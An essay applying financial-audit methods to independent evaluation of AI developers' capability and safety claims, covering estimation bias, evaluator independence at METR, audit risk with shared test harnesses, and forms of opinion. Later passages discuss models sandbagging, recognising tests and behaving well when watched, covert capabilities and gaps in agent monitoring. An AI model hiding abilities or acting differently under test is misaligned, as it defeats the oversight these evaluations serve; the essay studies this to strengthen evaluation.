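The third audit approach, looking at what happened afterwards, can also reveal bias. An auditor who reviews a bank's past loan-loss allowances may find that they were too low in seven years out of eight. An evaluator can similarly check a developer's old capability estimates against tasks that users have since completed with the model, later tests of it, and incidents.

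The evaluator calculates the *signed error* of each estimate by subtracting the developer's figure from the later one. A positive error means the developer underestimated the model. In the invented example below, each later figure comes from the same tasks and checkpoint.

| Estimate | Developer's figure | Later figure | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, hacking | 20% | 31% | +11 |
| Model A, biology | 45% | 43% | −2 |
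| Model B, hacking | 35% | 44% | +9 |
| Model B, biology | 52% | 58% | +6 |
| Model C, hacking | 48% | 61% | +13 |
| Model C, AI research | 30% | 34% | +4 |

The average error is about +7 points, and five of the six errors are positive. This alone is weak evidence of bias, because six coin tosses would produce at least five heads about 11% of the time. The hacking errors are more informative, since they average +11 points. If the developer now claims that Model D completes 42% of hacking tasks, and the threshold is 50%, an 11-point error would put the true figure at 53%. The evaluator should therefore spend most of the testing budget on hacking.

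The signs of the errors matter because they show whether the estimates lean consistently in one direction. Averaging only the sizes would give the same result for a developer who is always 10 points too low as for one who is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half.

#### Two estimates from February

In its February report, Anthropic estimated that the pace of its own progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so". In November, METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled after October 2025. The February estimate now looks too low.

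Anthropic had only about four months of data since October, and it said it had low confidence in its estimate. METR's figure is also an estimate, so the difference isn't purely Anthropic's error. An evaluator should record the miss without concluding that Anthropic ought to have known better.

Anthropic revised another February judgment itself. It had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It later discovered a gap in its misuse classifiers that had lasted eleven months, and the August report changed the February rating to "low". An evaluator can record that the original estimate erred in the company's favour, but not by how much, because Anthropic never defined either rating numerically. The error came from the unnoticed gap, so better elicitation would not have prevented it.

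#### Why hindsight can mislead

Later evidence about a model's capabilities is skewed toward successes, because users publicize surprising abilities but few people report failures. Later testers also try more setups and keep the best valid result. Later results would therefore mostly exceed even an unbiased developer's estimates, and an evaluator who expects the errors to average zero would mistake this for bias.

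Comparing the developer's estimates with those of people who had no stake in the answer can help reveal bias. If other developers and independent testers also underestimated hacking ability by about 10 points, the whole field is probably under-eliciting, and the developer's 11-point underestimate is ordinary. The speedup at Anthropic, for example, surprised METR's team, and Greenblatt's prediction was further from METR's later estimate than Anthropic's private figure was. Companies that benefit from underestimating AI progress are evidently not the only ones that do it.

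The evaluator should also separate what the developer could have found at the time from what only became possible later. Suppose 8 of the 13 points for Model C came from a harness released six months after the estimate. The developer's staff could have found at most the other 5. But if the claim covered the whole period when the model was available, all 13 points count against it, because attackers could use the new harness.

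People who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. To reduce this bias, an auditor can give a reviewer the original evidence without the outcome and ask for an estimate. If the reviewer also arrives at about 48% for Model C, the developer's figure was probably a fair reading of the evidence, even though it was wrong.

### What a pattern justifies

Under ISA 540, signs of possible bias are not themselves misstatements. Similarly, a developer can lean towards reassuring estimates and still be right that its model is below the threshold. Opus 4.6 is probably an example, because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion on other evidence despite the survey's serious weaknesses.

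A pattern of choices that favor the developer justifies more work. The evaluator can rerun the tests with the opposite choices, interview the people whose answers nobody questioned, and ask the developer to explain each change of method in writing. If the result stays below the threshold when every doubtful choice goes against the developer, any bias in those choices didn't affect the conclusion. If it crosses the threshold after one or two reasonable changes, the evaluator can report that the evidence doesn't support the claim, without accusing anyone of bias.

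Signed errors can't show that a developer meant to mislead, because a team that sincerely believes its model is weak can produce the same table as a team that wants it to look weak. Showing intent would take other evidence, such as a message telling staff which result to produce, or a test that someone deleted after seeing the score. Most evaluators will never see the company's internal messages.

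## Keeping the evaluator skeptical and independent

An evaluator can favour the developer without meaning to, just as the developer's own staff can. The evaluator might accept a weak test because nothing about it seemed odd. They might also notice a weakness but leave it out of the report because the deadline is tomorrow and the developer chooses which evaluators to invite next time. Researchers have studied both failures in financial auditors for decades.

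### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Nelson (2009), in *A Model and Literature Review of Professional Skepticism in Auditing*, separates skeptical *judgment* (recognising that something may be wrong) from skeptical *action* (doing something about it). In Nelson's model, auditors' knowledge, traits and incentives affect how they interpret the evidence, and therefore whether they suspect a problem. The same factors affect whether they act on the suspicion. Auditors also learn from the outcome, so one who got into trouble for raising a doubt may keep quiet the next time.

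Suppose a model fails 60 hacking tasks, and two evaluators read the transcripts. One doesn't notice that the model kept running out of tokens. The other notices but doesn't ask for a rerun, because it would take three days. Both publish the same score, and readers can't tell that the reports went wrong for different reasons. Training in how to read transcripts would help the first evaluator but not the second, who needs more time or a manager willing to accept the delay.

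An evaluation team that logs every doubt, including small ones, can tell whether it is failing to notice problems or failing to act on them. The team is missing problems if errors later come to light that nobody had logged, and it is failing to act if the log is full of doubts that nobody followed up.

An evaluator can be too skeptical. *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* (Nolder and Kadous, 2018) notes that researchers commonly measure skepticism by how high an auditor rates the risk of error and how much evidence the auditor demands. An evaluator who distrusted everything would score high on both measures but never finish the evaluation. Still, weak elicitation is common enough to justify some initial suspicion of a claim that a model is below a threshold.

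Personal traits matter most during a disagreement. According to IFAC's *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III*, a review of studies from 2013 to 2015, auditors with more integrity and fortitude hold firmer when they disagree with management. A team leader might consider this when choosing who discusses the draft findings with the developer, since the best engineer on the team may be the wrong person to send.

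### Weighing the claim before checking it

The interviews by Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous showed auditors checking estimates piece by piece. With Young, they tested a possible remedy in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (2015). They drew on a psychological distinction between a *deliberative* mindset, in which someone is still deciding whether to do something and is open to arguments on both sides, and an *implemental* mindset, in which someone has already decided and is thinking about how to do it. An auditor working through a list of procedures is probably closer to the implemental mindset.

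In the experiment, auditors judged whether a client's complex estimate was reasonable. Information from other parts of the audit contradicted some of management's assumptions. The researchers had first prompted some of the auditors to adopt a deliberative mindset. These auditors were better at spotting and using the contradictory information, and therefore at recognising that the estimate was unreasonable. Further analysis suggested that they had thought differently rather than just worked harder.

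This is encouraging because the intervention took little effort. But the auditors worked on a short case, and a prompt that helps for an hour may stop helping during an eleven-week engagement.

Before opening the developer's report, evaluators could write down the best reasons to think the model is above the threshold and the best reasons to think it is below, along with what they would expect to see in each case. They should return to the list every week or so. One person should also look for contradictions outside the test results. For example, if a developer claims that its model can't manage long projects, but its sales team is telling customers about a project the model ran for a week, the evaluator should ask for that project's logs.

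### Seeing the developer's number first

Even an arbitrary number can influence an auditor's estimate. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*, asked practising auditors how common serious fraud by executives was. They first asked one group whether it occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies, and another group whether it occurred in more than 200. Each auditor then gave their own estimate. The estimates averaged about 16.5 per 1,000 in the first group and about 43.1 in the second.

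A client's figure can have a similar effect. In *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments* (1982), Kinney and Uecker asked auditors what range of values they would accept for a figure without investigating it. Auditors who saw the client's unaudited figure shifted their range towards it, which made them less likely to investigate a wrong figure. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, found that management's view of a control problem's severity also influenced auditors.

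Unlike an arbitrary number, the developer's score is evidence, and an evaluator may be right to move towards it. But presenting the resulting figure as independent is misleading. Suppose the threshold is 45%, the developer reports 30%, and an evaluator who hadn't seen that figure would have estimated 46%. If the evaluator sees it and moves 40% of the way towards it, the "independent" estimate becomes 39.6%. Readers would then see two estimates below the threshold, even though the evaluator's own evidence supported one slightly above it.

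The usual precautions for an independent estimate, such as writing down an expected range before seeing the developer's scores, partly protect against anchoring on those scores. One team member can also black out the scores in documents the others need. The developer's adjectives may anchor people too, so the team should form a view of the risk before reading that the developer considers it "very low". If the team revises its estimate after comparing notes, it should record the old figure, the new one and the reason.

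### Supervisors who punish fruitless checks

An evaluator who notices a problem may have good career reasons to ignore it. Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked experienced auditors to rate a subordinate who had spent extra time investigating something suspicious. In one version the investigation uncovered a misstatement, and in another it didn't. The decision to investigate was equally sound in both, since the subordinate couldn't have known the result in advance, but the raters gave the subordinate lower marks when the investigation found nothing.

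Most good investigations find nothing. If a follow-up takes two days and one in ten reveals an important error, an employee who does ten of them will disappoint the supervisor nine times. That employee would be better off not looking, even though the organisation would probably be glad to spend 20 days finding an error that could overturn a safety claim.

Rewarding people for these checks may not be enough. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism? It Depends* (2022) that rewards didn't reliably make auditors more skeptical. The pressure also has several sources, and *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, a research review by Schaefer and Brazel, considers incentives and time together.

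The most direct solution is to judge the decision to run a follow-up before anyone knows the outcome. An evaluator who wants to rerun 60 tasks with a larger budget could explain why in a few sentences, and the supervisor could rate the proposal before the rerun starts. The team could also reserve perhaps 15% of its hours for follow-ups, so that nobody has to justify each one by its results.

Checks that find nothing are also valuable to AI evaluators because a rerun that leaves the score unchanged supports the developer's claim. Supervisors shouldn't consider such a rerun wasted time.

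### Can an honest evaluator be biased?

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argues that unconscious bias is a bigger problem in financial auditing than the usual worry, which is that some auditors will knowingly approve bad accounts. People who want to reach a particular conclusion tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour while sincerely believing they are being fair. Auditing is especially vulnerable because accounts leave a lot of room for interpretation, auditors depend on their clients for money and future work, and it is easier to approve someone else's biased judgment than to make a biased judgment oneself.

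In one experiment, participants estimated the value of a fictional company. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. Everyone had the same information and an incentive to match the value that impartial experts had given. The seller's auditors still gave values about 30% higher on average than the buyer's auditors did.

In another experiment, 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules than those who imagined working for an outside party. The relationship was hypothetical, and no money was at stake.

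If Bazerman and colleagues are right, neither ethics training nor the threat of punishment will fix auditors' bias, because biased auditors don't know they are doing anything wrong. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the bias either. Bazerman and colleagues recommended structural changes, such as hiring auditors for a fixed period during which the client can't dismiss them, and barring them from taking jobs with clients.

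The main objection to these experiments is that they leave out much of what keeps real auditors honest, including lawsuits, reputation and review by colleagues. In *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (2002), King found that group loyalty among the participants who played auditors could neutralise the bias. Evidence from real audits is also mixed. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no significant link between the fees an auditor earned from a client for non-audit services and the auditor's willingness to warn that the client might fail.

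The reply shows that a conflict of interest doesn't always corrupt the result, but AI evaluation has few of the restraints that the reply's argument depends on. Evaluators don't need a licence and are hard to sue for failing to elicit an ability. They have reputations to protect, but a mistaken claim about a model may never come to light. Evidence about capabilities is also at least as ambiguous as most financial accounts. So the argument of Bazerman and colleagues probably applies more strongly to AI evaluators than to the accountants they wrote about.

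One partial remedy is to give the evidence, with the company's name removed where possible, to a reviewer who has never met the developer's staff. The reviewer could also imagine working for an insurer that would have to pay if the safety claim were wrong. A large difference between the reviewer's conclusion and the team's would be a useful warning, although these steps won't make anyone neutral.

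### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives can work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to change this (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

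The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four features:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent staff revisited a random 20% of the audited plants to repeat the measurements, which the researchers called *back-checks*.
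- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The researchers also took their own measurements at plants in both groups, so they could compare what auditors reported with what the plants emitted.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit but below it.

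Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference.

Plants under the new system then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the worst polluters made the biggest reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

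The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the overall results don't show how much each one contributed. The experiment also wasn't a test of unconscious bias, since an auditor who reports a figure just below the limit at plant after plant, when the true figures are far above it, probably knows the reports are false. But better incentives should help with both deliberate and unconscious bias, because an auditor whom the plant can't hire or dismiss has less reason to want a particular answer.

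### What could work with few evaluators

Random assignment is the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to divide hundreds of plants among them, but perhaps only two or three organisations could properly test a given model for a given danger. With only three, a random draw would assign a developer the previous year's evaluator a third of the time.

The number of evaluators matters less if someone other than the developer chooses among them. A regulator or an independent fund could do this even with only two candidates, perhaps by drawing lots to decide which leads the evaluation and which checks it. An evaluator who published findings unfavorable to the developer would then still have a chance of getting the next job.

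Paying evaluators centrally should be easier. Developers could pay into a fund according to how much computing power they use, and the fund could pay the evaluators. METR relies on donations, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes charging market rates regardless of the outcome. Donors may lose interest, and a paying client can switch to another evaluator. A fund would address both problems if developers had to contribute and couldn't control how it spent the money. It could also buy computing time, so that evaluators wouldn't need free tokens from the company they were testing.

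Back-checks are the part most worth copying now, because they need only a second team and some access. Suppose an evaluator reports results on 50 tasks, and 5 of the results are wrong. If a second team rechecks 10 randomly chosen tasks, it has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the wrong results. The first team shouldn't know which tasks the second will choose.

Repeating the same test wouldn't be enough, though. In Gujarat, a second reading showed how much a plant was polluting, but a second test of a model may miss the same ability for the same reason as the first. The back-check should therefore use a different harness and a larger budget. The chance that both tests miss the same ability also makes the bonus for accuracy hard to copy. The fund could wait a year and base the bonus on what users achieve with the model, but it would then be rewarding evaluators partly for luck.

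In a small field, an audit may also need to use people with conflicts of interest without letting them decide the result. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a rule that American cardiology associations use when they write medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former employee of a developer could explain how its logging system works, while someone else decides whether the logs support the claim.

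Even honest reports might not change what AI developers do. The plants in Gujarat faced a regulator that could punish them, but an AI evaluator's report may lead only to criticism.

### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators such as METR "employee-like" access. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

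#### Social ties

METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, which treat having lived with or dated the people being audited as a conflict of interest.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to someone who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that the appointment came after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. That explains why such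 ties exist, but they could still compromise an evaluator's independence.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. The disclosures are unusually candid, but some of the arrangements they reveal are worrying. Bak-Coleman points out that METR's assessment of the speedup at Anthropic involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The team was small, so one person could have had considerable influence.

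The relevant independence standard, AEF-1, didn't prevent this. Its checklist requires evaluators to state whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, and METR could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. An evaluator should ask its staff about past jobs, consulting and current job talks, and take anyone who is negotiating with the developer off the project. This would be a small burden for METR compared with the doubt the job talks created.

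#### Staff

Anthropic employs thousands of people, whereas METR told the press that it had about 35 employees. Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's employees work directly on evaluating models. METR's website lists 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, but some of them may do other research.

Gyges's argument is a strong objection to the idea that METR could supervise everything Anthropic does, but a much weaker objection to METR checking a specific claim. A handful of people can test whether a survey supports a conclusion, or whether a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, and METR has done such work well. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep METR's assignments narrow.

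#### Money

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it does accept free tokens. Gyges objects that these tokens are the main product the companies sell and are worth millions of dollars. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used its free tokens mostly for data analysis in the speedup assessment. The tokens don't enrich METR's staff as a fee would, but METR would find it hard to do the same work without them. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Operational independence is hard to achieve for any evaluator that uses the developer's tokens, offices and computers.

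Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Even if it wasn't, METR should tell readers when a major donor, or someone funding that donor, has a stake in the company METR is assessing.

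#### Access that the developer can withdraw

METR's account supports this objection. In its report on four AI companies, METR wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships" with them, and that this affected some of its decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for pushing back on redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but in Nelson's terms, its staff noticed some problems and sometimes chose not to act on them.

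This is perhaps the most important of Gyges's objections, because METR can't solve it alone. METR can refuse money and move to another office, but it has no legal right to enter Anthropic. Amodei's comparison to a bank supervisor doesn't hold, because a bank supervisor has legal powers.

The comparison was Amodei's, however, and METR has been more modest. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything, and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Nine days after Gyges's essay, Cotra (2026) worried in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" came too early because the science was still so immature.

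#### What METR's critical findings show

METR has repeatedly published conclusions that developers would not have wanted to hear. It criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February report, and in November it found that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

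The November finding is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because a company preparing to sell shares may not mind an outside expert saying that its research is accelerating dramatically. The other two findings are more convincing, since no company benefits from readers learning that its evidence is thin or its monitoring has gaps.

METR also tends to criticise a developer's evidence while agreeing with the developer that the risk is low. The risk may really have been low, or METR may be comfortable criticising details but reluctant to reject the main claim. It is hard to tell which from METR's record, because 12 of the 15 model evaluation reports listed in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* involved a partnership with the developer. The other three were about models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, so any difference in tone might be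 due to the models rather than the lack of a partnership.

Readers can still use METR's findings if they treat criticism and reassurance differently. Suppose a neutral evaluator would criticise 80% of bad safety claims and 10% of good ones, and a lenient evaluator would criticise half as many of each, 40% and 5%. Criticism from either is equally strong evidence, because it is eight times as likely when the claim is bad. But reassurance from the lenient evaluator is weaker evidence, because it would reassure readers about 95% of good claims and 60% of bad ones, a ratio of about 1.6, while the neutral evaluator would reassure them about 90% and 20%, a ratio of 4.5.

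So even if Gyges is right about METR's ties, METR's criticisms deserve to be taken seriously. Its reassurances need more support, especially when they depend on evidence that the public can't see. For the speedup at Anthropic, that support could come from a second evaluator with no ties to either organisation. This evaluator would read a randomly chosen part of the redacted evidence and reach a conclusion before seeing METR's.

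## Working out how much assurance the evidence gives and reporting it

By the end of an audit, an evaluator may have rerun the developer's tests, made an independent estimate and listed the choices that favoured the developer. The evaluator then has to judge how likely the safety claim is to be wrong despite these checks, and report that likelihood without overstating or understating it.

### The audit risk model

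Financial auditors have a formula for the risk of approving accounts that contain a material error:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance that an item is wrong before anyone checks it, which is higher for goodwill than for petty cash. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own checks miss the error. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it.

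Auditors can't change the company's risks, so they mainly use the formula to decide how much testing to do. Suppose inherent risk is 50%, control risk is 40%, and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 25%. If the company's controls were useless, control risk would be 100%, and the auditor would have to reduce detection risk to 10%.

For a claim that a model is below a capability threshold, inherent risk is the chance that the model is above that threshold. The developer's own testing is the control, and detection risk depends on the evaluator's tests.

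The formula assumes that the auditor can judge the three risks separately and then multiply them. This is doubtful in finance, because managers who neglect their controls may also give the auditor bad records. It is even more doubtful in AI evaluation, because evaluators often use the developer's tools. Suppose the evaluator in the example above uses the developer's harness, and the harness keeps both of them from detecting an ability. Whenever the developer's tests miss the ability, the evaluator's tests miss it too, so detection risk is 100% in those cases. The audit risk is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 20%, four times what the evaluator believes.

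### Two clean results from one harness

The formula also doesn't quite give what readers usually want to know, which is the chance that the claim is wrong *given that* the tests found nothing. It gives the chance that the claim is wrong *and* every check misses the error.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold. Each test has a 70% chance of detecting a model that is above it and never flags one that is below. Out of 1,000 such models, we would expect 200 to be above the threshold and 800 below.

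*One test.* The test catches 140 of the 200 and misses 60. It also clears all 800 of the others, so 860 models get a clean result. The chance that a model with a clean result is above the threshold is 60 / 860 = 7.0%. (The audit risk formula gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, because it divides the 60 by all 1,000.)

*Two independent tests.* The second test misses 30% of the remaining 60, which leaves 18. The chance is now 18 / 818 = 2.2%.

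Suppose the two tests share a harness, and there is a 20% chance that it makes both miss, perhaps because it loses track of long tasks. Each test still detects 70% of models above the threshold overall, so when the harness works, each must detect 0.7 / 0.8 = 87.5%. Of the 200 models above the threshold, both tests miss 40 because of the harness. For each of the other 160, the chance that both tests miss is 0.125 × 0.125, or about 1.6%, so they miss another 2.5 models. The chance that a model is above the threshold when neither test flags it is therefore 42.5 / 842.5 = 5.0%.

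Because the two tests share a harness, the second adds less than half of what it should have. An evaluator who examined the tests one at a time wouldn't notice this, because each still detects 70%.

More tests in the same harness hardly help. A third clean result would lower the chance from 5.0% to 4.8%, and further tests could not lower it much more, because the harness would still hide the same 40 models. A clean result from a third test whose misses were unrelated to those of the first two would lower it to 1.6%. An evaluator with one week left should therefore use it to test in a different harness. This won't help if the model is sandbagging, since it could hold back in both harnesses.

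### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the chance that the model is above the threshold after clean results, under different assumptions. The first row is the example above.

| Chance before testing | Each test detects | Chance that the harness hides the ability | After one clean result | After two, independent | After two, shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 20% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
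| 5% | 70% | 20% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% | 23.1% | 8.3% | 17.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 13.0% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 70% | 30% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 7.0% |

The starting chance matters a great deal. If a model has a 50% chance of being above the threshold before testing, it still has a 17.5% chance after two clean results from one harness, which is too high to call "very low". Sharing a harness makes less difference when the tests are weak, because they miss so much for other reasons. In the last row, the harness accounts for every miss, so the second test adds nothing.

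False alarms have little effect on what a clean result shows, but they make a flag much weaker evidence. If each test wrongly flagged 10% of the models below the threshold, a model with one clean result would have a 7.7% chance of being above the threshold, instead of 7.0%. But a flag would no longer be proof, because only about 64% of flagged models would be above the threshold. The evaluator can usually tell whether a flag is a false alarm by checking whether the success that triggered it was valid.

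These inputs are invented, and an evaluator's real ones will be rough guesses. The overlap between two tests is easier to estimate than the other inputs. The evaluator could take 50 tasks that users have already completed with the model and run them in both setups. If each setup fails 15 tasks for unrelated reasons, they should have 4 or 5 failures in common. If they have 11 in common, the second setup adds much less than it appears to. The overlap is probably even larger for abilities that nobody has elicited yet, which are the ones the evaluator is worried about.

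I would not publish a figure such as 5.0% as though someone had measured it.

 The calculation is more useful for showing which assumption the conclusion depends on, and therefore where the remaining time should go.

### Four forms of opinion

Financial auditors put their conclusions in four standard forms. They give an *unqualified* opinion if they have enough evidence that the accounts are free of material error. They give a *qualified* opinion if a material error, or a serious gap in the evidence, affects only part of the accounts. They give an *adverse* opinion if errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading, and *no opinion* (a "disclaimer") if gaps in the evidence are that widespread.

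Suppose a developer claims that its model completes fewer than 50% of hacking tasks of a certain type with a budget of up to $2,000 per task, both as released and after a customer has fine-tuned it.

| Opinion | What the evaluator found | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | Strong tests in unrelated harnesses levelled off well below 50%, with and without fine-tuning. | "In our opinion, the model completes fewer than 50% of these tasks under the conditions in the claim." |
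| Qualified | The same, but the developer didn't allow fine-tuning. | "Except that we could not test the model after fine-tuning, in our opinion it completes fewer than 50% of these tasks." |
| Adverse | The model scored well above 50% on valid tasks. | "In our opinion, the claim is wrong: the model completed 64 of 100 private tasks within the stated budget." |
| No opinion | The developer supplied only a version that refuses most hacking requests. | "Because we could test only a version that refuses most of these tasks, we cannot say whether the claim is true." |

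The easiest mistake is to write an unqualified opinion when the evidence supports no opinion. An evaluator whose tests did not find an ability may feel that the claim has passed, even if the tests would probably have missed it. The conclusion and the limits of the evidence should be in the same sentence, as in the table, because a developer may quote only one sentence.

Real conclusions don't always fit these forms. Before Claude Mythos 5 came out, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's evaluations had solved, and METR couldn't set the bound. On those scores alone, an auditor would probably have given no opinion on the upper limit of the model's abilities.

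METR judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread nuanced instructions and choose poor measures of success, and the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. A small amount of evidence shared by Anthropic pointed the same way. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. This wording is useful for a provisional judgment because readers learn what METR believed and why they shouldn't rely on it too heavily.

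### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 is the IAASB's standard for assurance on things other than historical accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. It has two levels of assurance, and the conclusion is worded differently for each.

For *reasonable* assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects." For *limited* assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found a problem: "Based on the work described below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially wrong."

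Even when giving only limited assurance, a practitioner who finds a sign that the claim may be materially wrong has to do more work on it. The report must also summarise the work done, because "nothing has come to our attention" means very little if readers don't know whether the evaluator looked for three days or three months.

ISAE 3000 doesn't attach percentages to its levels of assurance, and the acceptable risk of error should depend on the harm. A 2.2% chance of error might be tolerable for a claim about a coding assistant but alarming for a claim about help with a pandemic weapon. Most outside capability tests would support limited assurance at best, because the evaluator has too little time or access to achieve a high detection rate.

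Many safety claims wouldn't qualify for either level of assurance. The standard requires suitable criteria, meaning that competent people could apply them to the same evidence and reach reasonably consistent conclusions. A threshold such as "fewer than 50% of these tasks" could meet this requirement, but "the risk is low" can't unless somebody defines "low".

### METR's October 2026 review

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a rating of this kind for *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

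METR's best guess was that the rating was right for the models Anthropic had in July. But it called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. If a method would give a reassuring answer whether the risk was high or low, that answer is weak evidence that the risk is low.

One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them do harm unnoticed. Others concerned whether the models were misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the damage. METR agreed with the overall rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Its agreement therefore gives little assurance about a more capable successor, even if Anthropic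 trains and monitors that model in the same way.

The argument also has a version of the shared-harness problem. Anthropic claimed that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was "very unlikely". It supported this with four narrower claims, using "unlikely" in two and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones could both mislead it if models behave well whenever they suspect a test. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

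Unpublished examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that evidence would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

None of the four forms of opinion fits this review well, but auditors can express a split verdict. At large American public companies, they give one opinion on the accounts and another on the controls meant to keep them accurate. A company can pass on its accounts and fail on its controls, for instance if the auditor found a large error that the company then corrected. METR similarly accepted the rating but rejected the idea that Anthropic's evidence established it, as it had with the staff survey in February's report.

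Evaluators should give these as two separate conclusions, because a developer can otherwise quote "METR agrees" and leave out the rest. METR's position might read:

> We think the risk from the models covered was likely low. The developer's evidence does not establish this, and we are not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. We agree with the developer mainly because these models have limited capabilities, so our conclusion should not be applied to more capable models.

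The review's criticisms deserve more confidence than its points of agreement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, without the employee-like access that METR received later. A careful reader can find a gap in an argument from the document alone, but confirming that the models were safe would take much more, including evidence that the document left out.

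### What the report should disclose

Readers can weigh a conclusion properly only if they know how the evaluator reached it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of disclosures, based on 25 earlier works and interviews with 10 experts. An audit card covers six features of an evaluation, and for each the evaluator should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations.

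Here is how an evaluator might fill in a card for the hacking claim. The details are invented.

| Feature | Example of a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are | Four engineers with experience in security testing. One worked for the developer until 2024. |
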